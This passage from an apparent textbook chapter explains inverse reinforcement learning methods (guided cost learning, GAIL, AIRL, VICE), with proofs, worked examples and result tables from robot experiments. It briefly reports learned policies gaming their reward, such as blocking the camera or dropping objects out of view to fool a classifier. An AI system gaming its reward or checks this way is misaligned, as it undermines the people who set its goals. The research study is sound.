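The controller adds random noise of a known size to its actions so the computer can calculate q. It also minimises cost minus entropy rather than cost alone, so it keeps trying varied motions. The researchers tested how much this matters on a simulated point mass, for which they knew the true distribution of motions. The full method came close to that distribution. Without the entropy term, the motions lost all their variety, and without the importance weights they became far too varied.

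The samples used to estimate Z also have to include the demonstrations. Otherwise the network can reduce the loss without limit by assigning ever higher costs to the robot's own motions, which drives the estimate towards zero. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened in practice. The demonstrations' low costs keep the estimate from collapsing. Nobody knows the probability density with which a human produces a demonstration, so the researchers approximate it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

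Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that this procedure is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces samples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Here the policy is the generator, and the discriminator calculates the probability that a motion is a demonstration from the learned cost and q:

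D(motion) = P(motion) / (P(motion) + q(motion))

Both versions weigh whole motions, which makes the estimates unstable. If a controller is 5% more likely to choose one motion's action than another's at each of 100 steps, it is 131 times as likely to produce the first motion. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the adversarial version and found that it learned very poorly for this reason.

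### Keeping a flexible cost function smooth

The cost networks for the simulated tasks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, but there were only 20 to 40 demonstrations per task. A network of this size can fit the demonstrations in many ways. For example, it could assign a low cost to the recorded states and a uniformly high cost everywhere else. This would make the demonstrations very probable, but a robot slightly off the recorded path would have no indication of which way to move.

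A common remedy is to penalise large network weights, but Finn and colleagues found this often insufficient, because some weights affect the cost far more than others. They instead added two penalties, or regularisers, that act on the cost along a motion. The first encourages the cost to change at a steady rate:

penalty = Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

where cₜ is the cost at time step t. Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 fall by the same amount each time, so the penalty is zero. Costs of 10, 10, 4 and 4 start and end at the same values, but the sudden drop brings a penalty of 36 + 36 = 72. This regulariser applies to both demonstrations and samples.

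The second applies only to demonstrations and discourages the cost from rising as the task proceeds:

penalty = Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]²

The researchers aim for a cost that falls at every step, but the formula as printed penalises only rises of more than 1. The idea suits tasks that end in a target state, such as a plate in a rack, because a competent demonstrator usually keeps getting closer to the target. It would not suit stirring a pot or walking, where the same positions recur.

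The researchers removed each regulariser in simulation, on a reaching task and on a task where the arm inserts a peg into a hole 10 cm deep. The steady-rate penalty improved the results in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The second penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties are hand-written assumptions in the cost function, so the method doesn't learn the cost from demonstrations alone, but they are much more general than a feature for an opponent's elbow.

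### Placing a plate and pouring almonds

The researchers then tested the method on a PR2, a research robot whose arms have seven joints. A person held the arm and guided it through each task. The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but its appendix gives 20 for the dish task and 30 for pouring.

In the dish task, the robot had to lower a plate gently into a particular slot. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot learned to use a tenth position between them. An attempt counted as a success if the plate was in the right slot and unbroken.

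Finn and colleagues also tried to write a cost function for this task by hand. The robot became fast but too forceful, and it cracked one of the plates during training. They don't give the formula, but a cost based on distance to the slot could easily have this effect. The distance is added to the total at every time step, so a faster arm has a lower total, and nothing in the formula represents the fragility of the plate. A designer could add a penalty for speed or force but would then have to tune its size, probably breaking more plates in the process. This is an anecdote about one attempt rather than a measured comparison, but it illustrates how the demonstrations conveyed the need to be gentle without anyone having to quantify it.

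In the pouring task, the robot held a cup with 15 almonds and had to tip them into another cup. The target cup stood in a different place for each demonstration, within an area of 28 by 13 cm, and the robot had to locate it from camera images alone. A separate network, trained without labels on 3,000 images from the demonstrations, reduced each image to the positions of two points, which went into the cost network. The success rate is the share of almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

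The table compares guided cost learning with the relative entropy method of Boularias and colleagues. The last column shows the results when the researchers trained a new policy from scratch on the finished cost function.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning | New policy on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
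| Pouring, linear | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning needed 90 attempts (seven and a half minutes of motion) for the dish, and 75 and 130 attempts for the two cup positions. The relative entropy method used 100 attempts for the dish and 150 for each cup position.

The linear cost has no hidden layers and is the squared length of a linear function of the inputs, so the best tilt of the cup can change only in proportion to the arm's position and speed and the image points. Pouring requires the cup to stay upright all the way to the target and then turn quickly. The robot failed with the linear cost, which can't express this motion, and succeeded with the neural network, which can. In Google Maps, by contrast, a neural network was hardly better than a weighted sum.

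Both methods used the same neural network and regularisers, so the large gap between them is mainly due to a sampler that improves during training. The comparison doesn't show how the older method would have done with features designed for the task, which is how its inventors used it. The study also didn't test whether a policy that simply copied the demonstrations would have managed the two tasks.

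### A cost that holds only near the demonstrations

The 34% in the last column shows the method's main weakness. The policy learned together with the pouring cost put most of the almonds in the cup, but a new policy trained on the same cost spilled about two thirds of them. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex tasks like this one, the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally.

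The samples are probably the cause. They come from a policy that starts close to the demonstrations and changes gradually, so the network learns little about the rest of the space and may assign low costs there by accident. While cost learning continues, updates tend to correct these errors, because if the policy moves into a region with a mistakenly low cost, its motions there become samples and the next update raises their cost. Once the cost is fixed, these updates stop, so a new policy can exploit the remaining errors.

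For this reason, the researchers suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function when the task is hard. The robot can still learn from demonstrations this way, but much of the benefit of inferring a cost is lost. A driver's reward applies to any destination in the same city, whereas the pouring robot needs a new round of cost learning, with about a hundred attempts, when someone moves the cup. The dish cost did work for new rack positions, so not every task has this problem.

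Later research found the same weakness in other kinds of learned reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call it a relearning failure. They trained rewards from comparisons between pairs of short recordings rather than from demonstrations, then froze each reward and trained new policies on it. In a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the reward worse for training new ones. They suspect that a better policy produces mostly examples of good behaviour, so the reward network learns too little about the states a new policy reaches while it is still clumsy. They regard a method whose reward can't train a new policy as a method for learning policies rather than rewards.

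New policies trained on a learned reward don't always fail. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested rewards inferred for Arctic shipping routes. With one method's reward, the policy trained alongside it reached its destination in only 4.2% of attempts, while new policies trained on the frozen reward did so in 59.2%. With another method's reward, the success rate averaged 35% but varied widely between training runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on rewards corrected with human feedback, and most did nearly as well as possible. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction. The original policy's success or failure is therefore poor evidence of whether the reward is good.

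### From image features to pixels

Another network reduced the camera images to two points before the pouring cost used them. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn costs directly from pixels and failed, because too many cost functions fitted the data. Images from the demonstrations also tend to look very different from images of the robot working alone, presumably in part because the person guiding the arm is in view. A cost network can then use these differences to separate demonstrations from samples without learning anything about pouring the almonds.

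Later work overcame this 2016 limit. In 2019, Singh and colleagues learned rewards from camera images, using pictures of success instead of demonstrations. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from ten demonstrations recorded as small camera images and joint readings, without the expert's actions. Their robot learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes, with a success rate of 82% for the best saved version and 68% for the last. However, *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent image-based rewards tend to memorise the appearance of the training scenes and misjudge the same task when the objects or the camera angle change.

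## Learning rewards that still work when the environment changes

The pouring robot's cost function failed to train a new policy even though the task had stayed the same. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to infer rewards that still work after the environment changes, for example when a robot loses the use of a leg. AIRL builds on an earlier method that produces a good policy but no reusable reward.

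### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why someone who only wants a policy should learn a reward first. They showed that if a computer infers a reward under the maximum-entropy model, with no restriction on the reward's form, a policy trained on that reward takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. A method can therefore train a policy to match these frequencies directly.

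An exact match isn't practical, because a few recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and the policy would have to avoid all the others. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, uses a discriminator to make the comparison less strict:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the computer records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator D, a neural network, takes a state-action pair and outputs the probability that it came from the expert. A training step lowers its cross-entropy loss, with the expert's pairs labelled 1 and the policy's labelled 0. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the policy.)
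3. The policy takes a step of reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as its reward, which is high for pairs that resemble the expert's. The size of the step is limited because the gradient is noisy.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, a) = e / (e + p)

where e and p are the frequencies of the pair in the expert's and the policy's behaviour. Suppose a left turn at a certain junction makes up 8% of the expert's steps and 2% of the policy's. Then D is 0.8 and the reward is −log 0.2, or 1.6. For a pair with the opposite frequencies, D is 0.2 and the reward is only 0.2. The policy learns to turn left more often, so the two frequencies approach each other and D moves towards 0.5.

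Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every state-action pair. Because the reward is the same for every action, it can't be used to train a new policy. A copy of the discriminator saved earlier in training is not much better, because its reward reflects which pairs the policy at that time chose less often than the expert, rather than which pairs help with the task.

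GAIL works well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

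### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The network learns only f, and π(a | s) comes from the current policy. Finn and colleagues had derived a discriminator for whole motions from guided cost learning, and this formula is its single-step version.

The policy's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

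because D / (1 − D) equals exp(f) / π. The first term is the learned reward. The second is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it keeps the behaviour varied, like the entropy term in guided cost learning.

When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. With this formula, D is 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert turns left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, f is −0.1 for left and −2.3 for right, so it still contains information about the expert's choices even though D is 0.5 for both.

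Under the maximum-entropy model, this logarithm is also the advantage of the action. This is the expected return after taking the action minus the value of the state, with entropy counted as part of the return. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, since a policy that maximises it behaves like the expert. But the reward it gives each action depends on where that action led during training. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action.

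### A maze with a moving wall

Suppose a small maze has two corridors from the start to the goal, but a wall blocks the far end of the right one. Each step earns −1 until the robot reaches the goal, without discounting. An optimal expert goes left. The value is −2 at the start, −1 in the left corridor and −3 in the right corridor, because from there the robot has to turn back. The advantage of a move is −1 plus the value of the next position minus the value of the current one.

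| Position and move | True reward | Leads to, in training | Advantage in training | Leads to, after the wall moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, left | −1 | Left corridor | 0 | Left corridor |
| Start, right | −1 | Right corridor | −2 | Right corridor |
| Left corridor, forward | −1 | Goal | 0 | Left corridor (wall) |
| Left corridor, back | −1 | Start | −2 | Start |
| Right corridor, forward | −1 | Right corridor (wall) | −1 | Goal |
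| Right corridor, back | −1 | Start | 0 | Start |

In training, the advantages lead a policy along the correct route, since every other move from the start or the left corridor earns less than 0. If the wall is then moved to the far end of the left corridor, a new policy trained on the true reward goes right and reaches the goal with a total of −2. A new policy trained on the stored advantages goes left and pushes against the wall forever, because both moves still earn 0, while the open route earns −2 − 1 = −3.

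The expert in the maximum-entropy model sometimes errs, so f is never exactly 0. The outcome is no better, because a new policy that maximises f plus entropy reproduces the expert's old action probabilities exactly, even if the walls have moved.

The advantages are the true reward plus a potential-shaping bonus, with the state values as potentials. Shaping should leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, but only if the bonus depends on the state the robot actually reaches. The stored advantages were computed using the old next state. If a program recalculated the bonus after every move, going right would earn −2, the step from the right corridor to the goal would earn −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and each push against the wall would earn −1, so the best policy would be to go right.

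### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' solution is to split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g depends only on the current state, so it can't encode that left was once the right way to turn. The shaping term h represents whatever else the discriminator needs. After training, the researchers keep g as the reward and discard h.

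The proof that g is the true reward, up to a constant, takes a few lines. Assume that the environment is deterministic and that the true reward r depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state. At the end of training f equals the advantage, so

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Collecting everything that depends on s on the left gives

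[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all states that can follow s. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, V − h is the same everywhere, so h equals V plus a constant and g equals r plus a constant.

The maze meets this condition. From the start, the robot can step into either corridor, which links the two corridors. From the left corridor, it can step to the start or the goal, which links those two. From the right corridor, it can return to the start or bump into the wall and stay where it is, which links the start to the right corridor.

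A robot on a chessboard that must move to an adjacent square at every step does not meet the condition. Its next square always has the other colour, so black and white squares are never linked. A bonus of 1 on every black square and a penalty of 1/γ on every white one would cancel out along any path, so no demonstration could reveal them. The condition would hold if the robot could also stand still.

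The leftover constant is harmless if it also applies after the robot reaches the goal, but it can change which behavior is best if the episode ends there. In the maze, adding 2 to the reward would turn each step's −1 into +1, and the robot would get more reward by wandering than by going to the goal.

The proof also assumes that training ends with a policy that matches the expert exactly. In an environment with random outcomes, f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage because it depends on a single sampled next state.

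Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. Their proof uses a reward stored by action, like the advantages in the table. Shaping is an exception if a program recalculates it from the actual next state.

### A crawling ant and other tests

The researchers first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where they knew the true reward. The state-only version recovered this reward. When they changed the transitions at random, a new policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal. The version with a reward for each state-action pair recovered something like the advantage, and a policy trained on it after the change did only slightly better than random actions.

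In a second test, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. New policies consistently reached the goal only when they were trained with the reward that depended on the state alone. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. To move at all, the ant had to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs, a movement that no demonstration had shown. The table gives the average scores over five runs.

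| What the researchers transferred | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the whole-motion method, new policy | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the whole-motion method, new policy | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without further training | −58.8 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward crawled forwards, while those trained with the other learning methods did not. Its score was still only 41% of what an ant trained on the true reward achieved. The comparison with GAIL is somewhat uneven, because GAIL's policy had no chance to practise with the new body. The comparison shows how badly copied behaviour can fail when the body changes, but not how much of AIRL's gain came from the practice.

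In these control tasks, the reward term g was a linear function of the state, and only the shaping term h was a neural network. A linear reward is probably enough for running forwards, where the goal is mostly speed. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether a reward would transfer as well if g were a neural network.

To partly remedy the weakness seen in the pouring cost, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

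The state-only restriction can hurt performance when the environment does not change. The researchers compared the methods on imitation alone, with 50 demonstrations per task.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
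| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state cut the score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, by more than half. Fu and colleagues don't explain the drop, which is possibly because the benchmark's own reward penalizes large actions, and a state-only reward can't represent that penalty. On the other three tasks, the score fell by at most 12%. Someone who wants to imitate an expert in a fixed environment therefore has little reason to accept the restriction.

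### A poker reward that failed without any change

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) tested AIRL on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Players learn the result only at the end of each hand, so a learned reward for every decision could speed up training considerably. The demonstrations were over a million decisions by strong players in online games, excluding folds because a player who folds never reveals their cards.

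The researchers used the version of AIRL that learns a reward for each state-action pair. The state-only version needs the actual next state during training, which is often unavailable when the data are recordings and there is no accurate simulator. They then trained new players on the learned reward and matched them against a player trained on the game's payoffs.

The player trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Folding every hand loses about 750 thousandths, and professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable.

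Silue and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-AIRL, won 96 thousandths per hand against the same opponent. It makes three changes to AIRL:

- The policy's loss includes a behaviour-cloning term, so the policy learns from the expert's actions directly as well as through the reward.
- The computer adds random noise to some of the policy's actions before the discriminator sees them. Otherwise, the policy soon resembles the expert so closely that the discriminator has few bad actions to learn from.
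- If the true rewards of the demonstrated actions are known, the network also learns to predict them. The poker experiment did not use this option.

In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents trained on AIRL's reward never learned to rock. A map of which action the reward favoured at each position and speed showed that it strongly favoured pushing right. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured each action in a sensible region. A weight of around 0.1 on the cloning term worked well in this task, but with a weight of 1 the discriminator no longer affected the policy, and performance fell.

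Across the six control tasks, new policies trained on the hybrid reward performed as well as or better than those trained on AIRL's reward. Silue and colleagues did not change the environment after learning the reward, and they acknowledge that their reward has no theoretical guarantee of transfer. Its success in poker is evidence that a reward can train a new player of the same game, but not that it would still work if the rules changed.

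### What demonstrations can determine

AIRL's proof depends on assumptions that later work made more precise. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns for an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model. With n states and k actions, a reward for every state-action pair consists of nk numbers. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one unknown per state, the state's value. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of values, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the expert's policy.

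A state-only reward has one unknown per state, so the expert's choices can be enough to determine it. But those choices usually give more equations than unknowns, so the observed policy may not fit any state-only reward. Using a state-only reward is therefore a substantive assumption about what the expert wants.

Cao and colleagues also corrected the condition on linked states. If an environment has only one action, which leads to a random state, all states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. A random environment must therefore also have at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. If it does, or if the environment is deterministic, a state-only reward can be determined up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

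When rewards may depend on the action, demonstrations in a second environment can supply the missing information, but only if the environments differ in the right places. The two maze layouts don't differ enough, because the moves into and out of the start are the same in both. Demonstrations in these layouts therefore can't reveal shaping based on the start's potential. Such shaping is harmless in both layouts but could mislead a policy in a third layout where those moves change. Cao and colleagues also warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

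Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Before the wall moved, no robot could step from the right corridor to the goal, so a reward of −100 for that step fits the demonstrations as well as any other number. More generally, for every state-action pair whose outcome probabilities change, and for any number, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and has that number as the pair's expected reward in the new environment. In practice, the learned reward for such steps depends on how the network happens to generalise.

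This is a worst case, and it requires a reward that depends on the next state. A state-only reward avoids the problem because it doesn't assign a separate value to a step that never occurred, but it still has to generalise to states that the demonstrations and the policy never reached.

### Experts who are not optimal

In the GAIL and AIRL experiments, the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, which probably fit the assumed model of the expert much better than people would. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard models of an expert leave out well-known features of human choice. For example, most assume a constant discount rate and indifference to risk, but people often discount the near future more steeply and take risk into account. In an experiment they cite, Chan and colleagues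 (2021) found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

An alternative avoids modeling the expert's mistakes in detail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They find every reward function consistent with each demonstrator's limit, then keep those common to all demonstrators. If the limits are correct, adding another demonstrator either shrinks this common set or leaves it unchanged.

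None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal if together they cover enough of the task. The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, which would be zero for a perfect result. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the demonstrators' frequent detours as something they wanted.

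The method must be given limits on the demonstrators' errors, and the researchers suggest tuning these limits when they are unknown. The experiment shows that several flawed demonstrators can reveal a reward, but because the grid never changed, it doesn't show that the reward would still work if someone moved the portals.

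## Learning a reward from pictures of success and yes-or-no labels

Even a flawed demonstrator must be able to get the robot through most of the task. People who can't do that can still photograph a finished task or judge whether a result is good. A success classifier turns these photographs and judgements into a reward.

### A classifier as the reward

In the basic method, a person trains a success classifier on images of success and failure, then freezes it. They then train a policy with log p as its reward, where p is the classifier's output for the current camera image. The table shows this reward at three moments as a robot pushes a mug towards a coaster, next to a yes-or-no reward that is 1 when p is above 0.5.

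| Position of the mug | p | Yes-or-no reward | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the coaster | 0.01 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Close to the coaster | 0.1 | 0 | −2.3 |
| On the coaster | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

A robot that has never gotten the mug to the coaster learns nothing from the yes-or-no reward, because all its attempts get 0. With log p as the reward, a push that brings the mug close to the coaster gets 2.3 more than one that leaves it far away.

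This guidance depends on p rising gradually, but a small change in the input can drastically change a neural network's output. Singh and colleagues therefore used mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images. A blend of 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image gets the label 0.7, so the network learns to change its output gradually. In simulation, mixup greatly improved the results for opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly worsened them for pushing a mug.

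A more serious problem with the recipe is that the policy can learn to produce images that the frozen classifier wrongly scores as successes. Suppose the classifier gives a high p to one in a thousand unfamiliar images by mistake. Its test accuracy would look excellent, but a robot that records 25,000 images during training will come across about 25 of these errors by chance, and reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour that led to them more frequent. Errors in the other direction do much less damage, because the policy avoids the images that the classifier underrates.

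*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives examples of such behaviour. Its reward networks learned from simulated camera images with recorded reward values rather than success labels, but the policies exploited them in the same way. In a cube-stacking task, the policy learned to block the camera's view of all the objects. In a lifting task, the arm dropped the object while the gripper was out of view, and the network still predicted a high reward.

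According to Singh and colleagues, a frozen classifier is safe from this only if its failure images cover the whole range of states the robot could reach. Nobody can photograph all of these states in advance, so later methods collect the missing failure images while the policy trains.

### Success as an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, developed a method called VICE. It treats success as an event that happens with probability p at each time step, and the policy tries to make the event likely. The designer first has to decide what "likely" refers to. A robot balancing on a unicycle should succeed at every step, while a robot throwing a block at a target has to succeed only once. For an attempt with T steps, the two probabilities are

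every step: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

at least once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

With two steps at 0.5 each, the chance of success at every step is 0.25, and the chance of at least one success is 0.75. Another attempt, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a 0.09 chance of success at every step but a 0.91 chance of at least one success, so the choice between these two measures can reverse which behaviour is better.

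The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a policy that maximises the sum of log p over an attempt is maximising the chance of success at every step. Anyone who uses the plain recipe has made this choice, perhaps without noticing. For a task that has to succeed only once, Fu and colleagues compute the probability backwards from the end of the attempt:

chance from now on = p + (1 − p) × chance from the next step on

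The formula uses only the probabilities, so nobody has to tell the robot whether the event happened. In a simulated throwing task with hand-written probabilities, policies trained for one success brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at the closest point, compared with 0.36 for policies trained for success at every step. The average distances were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 respectively.

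To learn the probabilities from examples, VICE reuses the AIRL discriminator, with success states in place of an expert's recordings:

1. A person supplies examples of states in which the task is done.
2. The policy acts, and the computer records the states it visits.
3. The classifier trains on both sets, with the person's examples labelled as successes and the policy's states as failures.
4. The policy takes a training step with the updated classifier as its reward.
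5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

If the policy learns to raise p by blocking the camera, images of the blocked view enter the next round of training as failures, and p falls again. The policy therefore generates the most important failure images itself, so nobody has to anticipate them.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a plain classifier whose failure examples came from a policy acting at random. They also trained policies on the true yes-or-no reward, which is 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the Maze task, a point moves through a maze to a goal; in Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a spot three metres away; and in Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five training runs.

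| Task and aim | Plain classifier | VICE | True yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, at least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, at least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, at least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the plain classifier, the ant barely got closer to the goal or even moved away from it. A random policy rarely gets far from the start, so the classifier had probably seen few failures from anywhere else. This makes the classifier a weak baseline. It would have been more likely to succeed if a person had deliberately recorded a wider range of failures.

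More surprisingly, VICE did better than the true reward on Ant and Pusher. The true reward is never wrong, but it is 0 until the robot happens to reach the goal region, and in some runs the robot never reached it. The learned probability rises as the robot approaches the goal region. In the maze, where the goal is easier to find by chance, the true reward did better than VICE.

For Pusher, the researchers also wrote a reward by hand that provides guidance along the way:

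reward = −0.2 × (distance from arm to cylinder) − (distance from cylinder to target)

They describe VICE's performance as comparable to this reward's, based on learning curves rather than final figures. The formula needs the cylinder's exact position, which is available in a simulator but not to a robot with only a camera. VICE worked from images, but it needed 10,000 examples of success for this task, 1,000 for the maze and 500 for the ant.

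### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Singh and colleagues addressed two problems with VICE. It needs ten thousand photographs of a finished task, which is too many for most users. It also discards its older experience after each policy update, so it needs millions of time steps, which are impractical to collect on a real robot.

To save practice time, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old data, kept all the robot's earlier images, and drew the failure examples from those images. The original method also needed an action with each success example, but a photograph has none, so they used the current policy to choose an action for each photograph.

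To reduce the number of photographs needed, Singh and colleagues let the robot ask for labels. At fixed intervals, the computer picks the image with the highest p among those recorded since the last question and shows it to a person, who answers yes or no. They also tried the standard rule of picking the images about which the classifier is most uncertain, but got poor results because that rule uses questions to make the classifier accurate everywhere. A policy exploits only images with a wrongly high p, and these are among the images with the highest p.

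The questions also work without VICE, in which case each answer adds one labelled image to an ordinary classifier's training data. When the two are combined, only a yes changes the training data, because VICE already labels all the robot's images as failures.

The researchers tested the methods on a real robot arm with seven joints whose only input was camera images. It had to push a mug fully onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success. The last four rows of the table show how often the trained policy succeeded in ten trials.

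| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combining VICE with questions gives the classifier more successes to learn from and uses every image the robot recorded. VICE alone had only 80 images of success, few enough for a network to memorise easily. Asking questions alone added labels for a few dozen images, less than 1% of those recorded.

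Ten trials are a small sample, since a policy that succeeds only three times in four would still get ten out of ten in about 6% of such tests. But the simulation results support the same ranking. With only ten success images and five training runs per method, VICE with questions opened a cabinet door in nearly every trial, while the plain classifier and the true yes-or-no reward failed in almost all runs.

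The book task also shows why a classifier can be more useful than a single picture of the goal. The shelf had several gaps, and the success images showed books in different ones. The robot usually chose the gap nearest to where it started. A robot trained to reproduce one goal image would have carried the book to the same gap every time.

On the cloth task, the hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its target failed. The comparison with the classifier is not entirely fair, because the policy trained on the hand-written reward received only the gripper's position, not camera images. Images probably wouldn't have helped, though, because that reward didn't measure anything about the cloth.

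The hand-written reward was also about as simple as possible. A designer could have added waypoints for the gripper to pass through on its way over the box, and the robot might then have draped the cloth without seeing it. The experiment shows that an obvious formula fails where a reward learned from 80 photographs and 50 answers succeeds, but not that every formula would fail. However, a reward based on waypoints would depend on the box and the cloth staying the same size and in the same place.

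### When the policy's successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as failure, which is nearly always correct early in training. Once the robot starts to put the mug on the coaster, the classifier has to learn that these images are failures while the person's nearly identical photographs are successes. Asking the person yes-or-no questions only partly helps, because a confirmed success is added to the success examples but also stays in the store of supposed failures.

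Suppose half of the policy's images now show success, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images. If it can't distinguish the person's successes from the robot's, its best output for a success is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, instead of 1. This does little harm, because failures still get 0. But the classifier can lower its loss further if it finds any difference between the two sets, such as the lighting or a scratch on the table. It may then give the robot's successes a p near 0, and the policy loses its reward for doing the task correctly.

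Xu and Denil pointed out this flaw in GAIL, which labels the policy's behaviour in the same way. They proposed treating the policy's images as unlabelled. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the classifier learns from positive examples and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives.

The method needs an estimate of η, the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss from calling all the policy's images failures then has two parts, a share η from successes and a share 1 − η from real failures. Nobody knows which images are the successes, but the person's examples show what successes look like, so the computer can estimate their part and subtract it:

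loss from real failures = (average loss from calling the policy's images failures) − η × (average loss from calling the success examples failures)

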